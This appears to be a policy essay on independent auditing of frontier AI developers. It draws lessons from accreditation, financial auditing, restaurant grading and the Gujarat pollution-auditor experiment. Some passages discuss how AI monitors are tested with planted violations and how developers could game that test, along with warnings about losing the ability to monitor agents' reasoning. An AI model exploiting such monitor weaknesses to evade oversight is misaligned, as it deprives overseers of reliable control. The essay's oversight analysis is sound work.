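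The terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the scopes are very narrow and that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. OpenAI added that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

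Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article's complaint that the four assessors have different terms is weaker, because they have different jobs. Transluce can judge the quality of a test without seeing everything that METR needs to investigate a training run. The power to approve team members is more worrying, since a developer could use it to keep out the people most likely to criticise it harshly, and readers of the report would not know it had done so.

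Money gives a developer another way to influence an auditor. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August it announced around $71 million in commitments, raised over six months, so it could keep operating if it lost a developer's goodwill, but it would still lose the access that developer provides, which donors can't replace.

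According to Clubic, Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has business ties to Anthropic, and its AI business, Faculty, is preparing to evaluate the company, which makes Accenture hard to judge under that rule.

Goodfire had a different kind of conflict. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor has more at stake than a fee if its client might one day buy it. OpenAI's terms for the assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so readers of Goodfire's findings can check whether the disclosures mention this history.

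### What staff may tell an auditor

Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the missing attestation limits the conclusions.

An engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for nine days in June. If the logs have a nine-day gap, Apollo can use them as evidence and publish the finding. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, the public would learn of the refusal but perhaps not that the monitor was off.

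There are good reasons for such a rule. The engineer may have confused two monitors or be repeating a colleague's story, so looking for a second source is ordinary good practice, and someone at OpenAI is accountable for an attestation. But the rule works badly for facts that leave no record. If a manager told a team not to write up an incident, the team's memory might be the only evidence, and OpenAI would have to confirm an accusation against itself. The terms do not make clear whether it would be enough for several employees to independently give Apollo the same account.

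When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI also learns that someone shared information. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, so it may quickly guess who. Employees outside that group cannot approach Apollo in confidence, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request statements about things they learn informally. Both routes go through OpenAI, so neither helps an employee who wants to report something the company would rather hide.

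By contrast, Anthropic's staff may by default share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in the few categories closed to METR. Employees who know these exceptions don't have to ask permission each time. The team may not share what it hears with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This partly addresses the concern about leaks without limiting whom the team can talk to.

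### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with its assessors, it dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* summarises the first report of the dismissals, by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI accused the three of handling sensitive information outside approved procedures, including passing material to an external AI safety organisation. The reports did not identify the information or the organisation, and the newspaper did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

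Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

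On October 8 the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors in. They also defended Balesni's conduct, saying he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

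OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement, which says an investigation found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, said the company is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and promised to continue working with outside assessors. They did not describe the violations, because OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private.

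Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence it cannot properly publish. But the three researchers have given specific accounts of what the company told them, and its public statement does not address those details. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the worst he feared has not happened, but Korbak said the terms showed that OpenAI was quietly retreating from its promise of employee-like access.

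The effect on other employees does not depend much on which account is correct. If the three broke a clear rule, colleagues who know the rule can avoid breaking it, but those who are unsure what is allowed, and know that three people lost their jobs after working closely with outside safety groups, have an obvious reason to tell an auditor as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by publishing a list of what staff may tell an auditor and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

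## What do accreditation and financial auditing disclose, and to whom?

AI auditors still negotiate their publication rights in each contract. In older fields, a law or written standard usually settles in advance what auditors may publish. The closest comparisons are the certification of management systems under international standards, the accreditation of American colleges and hospitals, and American financial auditing. In all of them, assessors see far more than the public does, but the rules differ on what the public can see and which events require further disclosure.

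| Who is assessed | What they hand over | What becomes public | What usually stays confidential | What triggers wider disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies seeking an ISO certificate | Policies, records, interviews, site access | Validity and scope of the certificate | Audit report | Suspension or withdrawal, which changes the certificate's status |
| US colleges | A self-study, documents, a site visit | Decisions, with reasons for the most serious | Self-study | Probation or loss of accreditation |
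| US hospitals | Records and access for an inspection | Accreditation status | Inspection report | Federal enforcement action |
| Companies that hold customer data (SOC 2) | A description of their systems, records of their controls | Nothing, unless they also commission a public SOC 3 report | Tests and results, except to customers and similar readers | The company's own choice |
| US audit firms | Working papers from selected audits | Faults in those audits, without the client's name | Criticisms of the firm's quality control | Failure to fix them within 12 months |

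### Certificates and registers

A company that wants a certificate for how it manages quality, information security or AI hires a certification body. An accreditation body, often the only one in its country, checks that the certification body is competent. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, requires them to publish which certification bodies they have accredited and for what scope, along with any suspensions or withdrawals of accreditation.

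Certification bodies have to disclose much less about their own clients. Under the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, anyone who asks can find out whether a certificate is valid, which standard and activities it covers, and the city where the client is. In exceptional cases the client can ask to restrict even this, for example on security grounds. The audit report goes to the client and stays confidential unless the client agrees to release it or the law requires its release. A certification body may grant a certificate while minor faults remain if it has accepted a plan to correct them, and someone who looks up the certificate won't learn about those faults.

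ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements on what auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend, but the audit report stays confidential. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for managing AI risks, but it doesn't show whether the company's monitors catch a misbehaving model.

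A rule from information security would be useful in AI audits. Under ISO/IEC 27006-1, the certification body must ask the client before the audit which records it will withhold as confidential. If the body decides it can't audit adequately without them, the audit must wait until the client grants suitable access. METR and Redwood learned how incomplete their first OpenAI transcripts were only after they had started work.

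Publishing the scope of an assessment also makes it easier to notice when a company uses a narrow result to support a broader claim. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed 100 per cent accuracy across all demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method. The claim did not address legal challenges to how Clearview had obtained its pictures of faces.

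### Colleges

American students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited colleges, so accreditation is formally voluntary but effectively required. WVPE's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026) explains that colleges pay membership dues to private accreditors, which review their teaching, staff, facilities and finances. A college normally starts by writing a self-study, its own account of how it meets the accreditor's standards. A team made up mostly of people from other colleges then visits.

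The accreditor must publish bad news faster than good news. The federal rule in force in August 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Notification of accrediting decisions*, gives the accreditor 30 days to announce that it has granted or renewed accreditation. If it puts a college on probation or withdraws its accreditation, it must tell the public within one business day of telling the college. The college then has seven business days to tell its current and prospective students. When the accreditor denies or withdraws accreditation, it must also publish a brief summary of its reasons and any official comments from the college within 60 days. It does not have to do this for probation, so students may learn that their college is on probation without learning why.

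That will change in July 2027. In August the Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026) proposed replacing the brief summary with the decision letter or a clear explanation. Accreditors would also have to keep a public record of all their actions for at least five years, apparently including the letters that explain probation. Colleges would have to disclose any finding that they had broken a standard as soon as the correction period began. They could then have up to four years to comply, so students would know about a fault long before the deadline for fixing it.

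The Department received about 7,000 comments and issued the final rule in October with "no substantive changes", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. It had already agreed on much of the text with a committee of higher education representatives in the spring, which left little for commenters to influence. Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026) notes that the rule lets accreditors adopt its provisions early, starting in January.

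#### What commenters can see

A separate rule, 34 CFR 602.23, requires accreditors to announce that a college is under review and to invite outsiders to comment on its qualifications, in writing or at a hearing. The new regulations do not change this requirement. But the rule does not require anyone to publish the self-study, so whether commenters can read it depends on the college and the accreditor. WSCUC, which accredits many universities in California, has published its visiting teams' reports and decision letters since 2012, but only after the decision.

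A former student can still tell the accreditor that the college cancelled half of her courses, but she cannot dispute the college's explanation if she has never seen it. Such comments can give an accreditor useful leads but are a poor check on the college's own evidence. The rule also does not require the accreditor to explain what it did with a comment.

Formal complaints may not work much better. FIRE, a free speech group, writes in *The good, the bad, and the vague* that it has reported several colleges to their accreditors for breaking standards on free expression, and that the accreditors usually rejected or ignored the complaints with little explanation. This is FIRE's own account, but without published reasons, nobody else can tell whether the accreditors were right.

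The new rule will let students and staff raise concerns more directly. It will require accreditors to offer them at least one way to do so, such as sign-up meetings, surveys run by the accreditor, or confidential interviews with people the accreditor picks at random. That is better than Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI, where OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview.

Even a clear duty to disclose needs someone to enforce it. In October the Education Department gave the main accreditor of cosmetology schools 12 months to correct a long list of failures. One, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department gives cosmetology accreditor 1 year to remedy concerns*, was that it had not made sure schools told students about sanctions. The schools had an obvious reason to keep quiet, as would an AI developer that had to announce its own bad audit.

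### Hospitals

To qualify to treat patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, an American hospital can be inspected by state officials or by a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) explains that accreditors' standards must be at least as strict as Medicare's own.

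Patients can read much more about a hospital if state officials inspected it than if an accreditor did, because state findings are public and accreditors' reports mostly are not. A federal statute, available on govinfo, bars the health department from disclosing those reports unless they cover home health agencies or hospices or relate to enforcement action.

In April 2017, CMS proposed that accreditors publish the reports themselves, along with the hospitals' plans for correcting faults. It withdrew the proposal in August because ordering accreditors to release what CMS was forbidden to release could look like an attempt to get around the law. A change would therefore probably have to come from Congress.

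The usual argument for confidentiality is that hospitals will be more open about their faults if the public can't read about them. This is a good reason to protect a nurse who reports her own mistake, but it is less persuasive for inspections, because inspectors can walk the wards and read the records themselves. State officials inspect hospitals even though their findings become public.

#### How often accreditors miss things

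Congress receives figures on how well the accreditors do their job. State officials reinspected a sample of hospitals after the accreditor's visit. If they found a serious fault and the accreditor had not reported a comparable one, CMS counted the accreditor's inspection as having missed something. In the 2019 fiscal year, this happened in 42 per cent of the hospital inspections that state officials checked. That figure is high, although it probably overstates the accreditors' errors because some of the faults may have arisen between the two visits.

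The rate for home health agencies, whose reports the government may disclose, was only 8 per cent. The difference is not good evidence that publication lowers the rate, because hospices had a rate of 19 per cent when their reports were still confidential, and both kinds of provider are simpler to inspect than a hospital. The figures are also old, because CMS suspended these repeat inspections during the pandemic and had not resumed them when it issued its new rule in June 2026.

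Under that rule, government inspectors will watch accreditors at work. According to a CMS fact sheet (2026), accreditors with unacceptable scores will have to submit a public plan of correction. The rule also limits the paid advice that accreditors may sell to the hospitals they inspect, because some had been selling it shortly before an inspection. After the rule takes effect in June 2027, patients will be able to learn that an accreditor is unreliable, but they still won't be able to learn what it found at their local hospital.

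### Financial auditing

A listed company gives its auditor access to its ledgers, contracts and staff. The auditor publishes an opinion a few pages long in the company's annual report and keeps its working papers private. For most larger American companies, the opinion must also describe the matters that required the hardest judgements and how the auditor dealt with them. METR's November assessment would have been easier to judge if METR could have described its most uncertain question, about bottlenecks, in this way.

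American securities rules also require a company to file a public notice within four business days if it dismisses its auditor or the auditor resigns. The notice must describe any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's description.

#### SOC 2 and SOC 3

Accountants also examine how companies protect their customers' data. A SOC 2 report contains a description of the company's systems and the auditor's opinion on its controls. The fuller version, type 2, also lists each test of those controls over a period of months, with the results, including any failures. Professional standards restrict the report to readers who know enough to interpret it, mainly customers, business partners and regulators. Companies usually ask these readers to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A SOC 3 report leaves out the tests and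 results, so the company can give it to anybody. Its readers see the auditor's opinion but not the individual failures, and an auditor can give a favourable opinion despite a few failed tests.

Business customers of AI developers could use something like a SOC 2 report on safety. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes a hypothetical news site that buys an AI tool to make its articles more interactive. The tool adds a poll to a story about a woman's death, inviting readers to guess how she died. The supplier already knew that the tool produced controversial polls. It had banned certain words but had not retested the tool or told the site about the problem. A confidential report listing failed tests and fixes that had not been retested would have warned the editors.

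Confidential reports to customers would not be enough for the most dangerous AI systems. SOC 2 works because the people who read the report are largely the people whose data is at risk. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers and will not have had access to the report.

#### Inspections of audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. The inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often risky ones, and read the working papers. In 39 per cent of the audits they examined in 2024, they found that the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. The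 rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors often choose risky ones.

The PCAOB publishes these faults without naming the audited company. But under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, its criticisms of the firm's quality control stay private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. This gives the firm a reason to fix them quickly and lets it discuss its weaknesses with inspectors without immediately alarming its clients.

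But investors can wait a long time for the criticisms that do come out. In October 2011 the PCAOB published its criticisms of Deloitte's quality control, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest audit firms. The criticisms came from a 2007 inspection and a report dated May 2008.

Research on these reports suggests that clients care more about the part the PCAOB withholds than the part it publishes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that companies did not treat the published reports as a useful signal of an audit firm's quality. They concluded that outsiders knew less about audit firms than under the earlier system of peer review, which had disclosed weaknesses in quality control. In *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, Nagy (2014) found that smaller audit firms lost market share after the board published its criticisms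 of their quality control. Firms that fail to fix these problems in time may be worse in other ways too, so publication may not explain the whole loss.

Inspections can also improve audits without much publicity. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. This is a reason to give an AI regulator access to auditors' working papers even if the public never sees them.

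### Which practices would work for AI?

A public register would be the easiest practice to copy. It could list each auditor, the kinds of work it is competent to do, and each audit it has started, including the developer, the models and the questions being examined. If a developer withdrew, the entry would change from "under way" to "withdrawn", and the auditor could add a letter like the one a dismissed financial auditor writes. Developers could then no longer withdraw without public notice, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report* allowed them to do.

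Entries in an AI register would need to expire much sooner than an ISO certificate, which normally lasts three years. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An entry could list the changes that would make it expire, such as a new model or a weaker filter, and the developer would have to report any that occurred.

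Publishing the reasons for adverse decisions would also help, but an AI auditor usually has no decision to announce. An accreditor can withdraw a college's accreditation, whereas METR can only write that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. AI auditors would therefore need to agree on which findings count as adverse. A sensible list would include a safeguard that misses its stated target, a false claim in a risk report and a developer's refusal to give auditors the access they need.

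The PCAOB's rule would give developers time to fix security faults, but 12 months is far too long for AI. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out five months apart. A developer with a year to fix a monitor could replace the model it monitored and call the criticism out of date. It would be better to announce the fault at once, as colleges will have to, and withhold only the details until a fixed date. The auditor, not the developer, would decide whether the repair had worked, and the finding would also apply to any new model that used the same monitor.

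Some disclosure practices work only when many organisations are audited, and there are few AI developers to audit. The PCAOB can keep a company anonymous because it is one of thousands, but readers would quickly guess which of a handful of AI developers had a particular monitoring system. A published error rate for auditors would also be unreliable with so few audits. CMS-approved accreditors inspect more than 9,000 healthcare providers a year, while the White House Accord includes six companies. If a second team repeated one audit at each of the six and found that the first team had missed something serious in two of them, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 70 per cent. Publishing what each repeat audit found would be more useful than publishing the overall rate.

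Pass-or-fail certification is the practice least ready to transfer to AI. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed in other fields had specific standards, which they contrast with audits of companies' environmental and social records, where vague criteria can turn certification into a rubber stamp. Farley and Lansang note that AI has no universally accepted audit standards, though they think the government should require audits and oversee the auditors. Without better standards, a public list of developers that have "passed" would mostly reward those whose auditors set an easy test. A narrower statement, such as "the monitor caught 40 of 50 planted violations in May", does not require an agreed pass mark.

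It would also be hard to discipline a bad AI auditor. The Department of Education did not withdraw recognition from the cosmetology accreditor, partly because so many students depended on the roughly 1,300 schools it oversees. If an approved AI auditor lost its status, developers would have even fewer replacements to choose from than those schools would have had. Regulators could more credibly threaten lesser penalties, such as the ban on new clients that the Department imposed or a public correction plan like those CMS will require.

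A government that approves auditors can influence what they look for. Accreditors will have to consider intellectual diversity when they review colleges, and WVPE reports that critics expect the Education Department to use this requirement to police political speech on campus. The Department says it is not forcing accreditors to adopt particular standards, according to Higher Ed Dive. An AI regulator with similar powers could press auditors to study a model's politics instead of its safeguards. If approved auditors had to publish their criteria and any changes to them, outsiders could at least see when the focus of audits shifted in this way.

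## Does publishing inspection results change behaviour?

A public register of AI audits would create work for developers and auditors, which is worthwhile only if the register changes somebody's behaviour. Smaller audit firms lost clients after the PCAOB published its criticisms of them, but that does not show that audits improved. Researchers have studied the question more closely in restaurants, hospitals and factories, where they could sometimes measure illness, deaths or pollution as well as inspection scores.

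### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In response, county inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with a hygiene grade in January 1998, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared inspections, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after grade cards were introduced. Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 per cent more than a B. Scores could have risen because inspectors became more generous, so the hospital figures were the important test. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 per cent, compared with the rest of California and with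 admissions for other digestive disorders.

This became the standard example of successful disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found it cited in 61 per cent of the debates they could identify about adopting restaurant grades. The researchers had relied on it themselves for three years before re-examining it.

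They first reproduced the result, then extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26 and added state illness reports, which include many patients who never went to hospital. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original data began in 1995. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Illness peaked in about 1994 and was still falling when the grade cards arrived. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

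Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test by applying the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had, but the method found almost the same "effect" there. The original model also assumed that admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but the first were falling and the second rising. The table shows their estimates for compulsory cards in 1995–1999, converted to percentages. The first row differs from the original 20 per cent because they had to group the data slightly differently.

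| Places compared | Trends for the two kinds of illness | Change in foodborne admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles with the rest of California | Assumed the same | 27% fewer |
| Other southern counties, which had no new cards, with the rest of California | Assumed the same | 24% fewer |
| Los Angeles with the rest of California | Separate | 18% fewer |
| The same, adding campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning | Separate | 10% fewer, which could be chance |
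| Los Angeles with other southern counties | Separate | None |

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, accepted that admissions had not fallen significantly more in Los Angeles than in the rest of the south. They suggested that the grade cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the supposed effect appeared across ten counties within three months, before inspectors could have visited most restaurants in Los Angeles itself. The outbreak is a much better explanation. Nobody has overturned the findings on scores and revenue, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine.

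#### A randomised trial

King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant grades in 2017. Officials would not exclude any part of the county, so researchers randomised the order in which four areas received grades. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, found no appreciable effect on foodborne illness or hospital admissions. Reported illnesses were 14 per cent higher with grading, which may well be chance, and the data are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 7 per cent. The trial covered little more than a year, so it could have missed a small or slow benefit, but it is strong evidence against an immediate 20 per cent fall in illness.

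The county also hired outside inspectors to observe kitchens without grading them, and they saw no clear improvement. The county's own inspectors recorded far fewer of the critical violations that counted towards a grade, but about as many of the minor ones that did not. The most likely explanation is that these inspectors became reluctant to record violations that would lower a restaurant's grade. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho had already found grade inflation in San Diego, where 90 points earns an A.

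Customers respond to grades, especially if they see them while choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to the others, and by a further 9 per cent when the site added a prominent warning. Restaurants with a warning were also less likely to get another. Their kitchens may have become cleaner, or the city's inspectors, whose scores determined the warnings, may have become more lenient.

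### Heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that are not in the data. A surgeon can therefore lower their published death rate by turning away the riskiest patients, without operating any better. In a 1996 survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the published rates.

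In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this in the records of elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. They included every such patient who reached hospital, not just those who had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

Bypass operations became more common in the two states, but only among patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year, and those patients benefited slightly. Patients who had been in hospital were generally sicker, and they did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and with another heart attack by 0.5 points from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but not clearly in the other. Hospital spending rose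 for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

Studies of New York's own results had been much more favourable. Hannan and colleagues (1994) found that deaths after bypass surgery fell substantially once the state began publishing. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among New York's elderly bypass patients fell 33 per cent between 1987 and 1992, against 19 per cent nationally, and saw no sign that elderly patients were losing access to surgery. Other researchers reported that badly rated hospitals had changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones had gained business.

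Dranove and colleagues objected that a falling death rate among patients who had surgery could mean only that surgeons were choosing healthier patients. When they restricted their own analysis to bypass patients, they too found an apparent improvement. This is a serious objection to the favourable studies, but surgeons may have become both better and more selective. The data also end in 1994, about four years after New York's first report and two after Pennsylvania's, so they provide little evidence about hospitals that took longer to improve. Dranove and colleagues did find one clear benefit, that more of the sicker heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals.

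### Garment factories

Five clothing factories occupied the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh. Cracks appeared in the building on April 23, 2013. Shops and a bank on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back the next morning. The building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people.

Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under schemes that foreign clothing companies used to check their suppliers. These "social audits" focused on matters such as working hours and child labour, and the reports were confidential. A bigger failure than secrecy was that the auditors had not assessed the building's strength, so publishing their reports would not have warned anybody that it might collapse.

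In May 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Under it, engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards. The Accord put their reports online, along with a repair plan for each factory that listed faults, deadlines and progress. By the Accord's own count, factories had completed about 85 per cent of the repairs after five years.

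In 2015 the Clean Clothes Campaign and three other labour groups read the published repair plans for H&M's preferred suppliers and found that many had missed their deadlines, including some for safer fire exits. The groups could not have done this if the audits had been confidential, or if the inspection reports had been published without dated repair plans.

But the Accord was also a legally binding contract. It required brands to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs and to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions could take brands to arbitration, and did so twice. The inspectors were also better qualified to assess buildings than the social auditors had been, and they worked in the aftermath of a disaster that drew worldwide attention. Any of these could explain the repairs. Nobody set up a comparison of similar factories under the same contract, some with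 public reports and some without, so the effect of publication can't be separated from the rest.

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival scheme set up by North American companies, also published inspection results and cut off factories that failed to make repairs, but it gave unions no comparable right to arbitration. It reported that its factories had completed more than 90 per cent of their repairs. This suggests arbitration may not have been essential. However, many factories supplied members of both schemes, so the Accord may have caused some of the repairs the Alliance counted.

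### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditing did not involve publishing the audits. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The auditor's report goes to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although measuring emissions properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

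The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
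- In the second year they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the readings that the engineers checked were falsely reported as within the legal limit. Auditors often reported figures just below that limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, false passes fell by 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had merely attracted more honest auditors.

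Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

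Suppose the regulator had published the old reports, and 40 of 100 plants were over the limit (the 40 is invented, but the other figures follow the experiment). Auditors would have passed 29 of those 40, so the public list would show 11 plants as offenders and 89 as compliant, and about a third of the 89 would be over the limit. With 80 per cent fewer false passes, the list would show 34 offenders, and only about 6 of the 66 plants that passed would be over the limit. Publishing the first list could make matters worse, because customers who trusted it would reward plants for hiring lenient auditors.

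### When would publishing AI audits work?

Diners can compare two restaurants because the same inspectors apply the same rules to both, but readers of AI audits can't yet compare companies this way. The assessors at OpenAI have different tasks from one another and from METR's team at Anthropic, so their reports will not show which company monitors its models better. Auditors could make results more comparable by planting similar violations in each company's internal work and publishing the share that company's monitors catch.

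Developers can also game a common measure. They could tune their monitors to the violations they expect, or keep the tasks that are hardest to monitor out of the audit, as surgeons kept difficult patients out of their statistics. Auditors can make this harder by inventing new violations for each audit and by sampling from all of a company's internal runs, including those the monitors never read. Ho recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that outsiders can examine how well a grading system works. For AI, auditors could publish the result for each planted violation, without the details that would help an attacker. Readers could then see whether a monitor passed only because most of the violations were easy to catch.

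Comparison is also difficult if developers choose whether to publish. *Incomplete Disclosure* studied restaurants that could decide whether to display their grades. The best A restaurants often did not display theirs, while weaker A and better B restaurants did so to stand out. Customers could not assume that a restaurant that displayed no grade was dirty. An AI developer that publishes nothing may have a bad audit or just a good reputation, so audit results would be more informative if every developer had to publish them.

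Someone also has to be able to act on the results. A diner can walk to the next restaurant, but only a few companies make frontier models, and their models may share the same weaknesses. Most individual users would probably keep choosing by price and ability. Large business customers and government departments have more influence, as the clothing brands did in Bangladesh. They could require a dated repair plan in their contracts and stop buying if the developer missed its deadlines. They would have less influence over models that a developer uses only internally.

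Checks on auditors are currently the weakest point. Raji and colleagues argue that independent selection and payment of auditors are critical. They cite HireVue, a company that sold AI hiring tools. HireVue hired a consultancy to audit its tools and controlled the publication process, and accounts of the audit's findings conflicted. Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to return.

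Parts of the Gujarat system would be easy to copy. The six companies in the White House Accord could pay into a common fund that hired the auditors at fixed rates. Random assignment would be harder, because few auditors have the skills and some have conflicts of interest with particular developers. But an independent body could choose at random among the auditors suited to each job. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit, which would cost much less than repeating whole audits. Repeating tests is in one respect easier for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, whereas a developer can keep a copy of the exact model and monitor that the auditor tested. Interviews and judgements about a company's culture would still be difficult to repeat.

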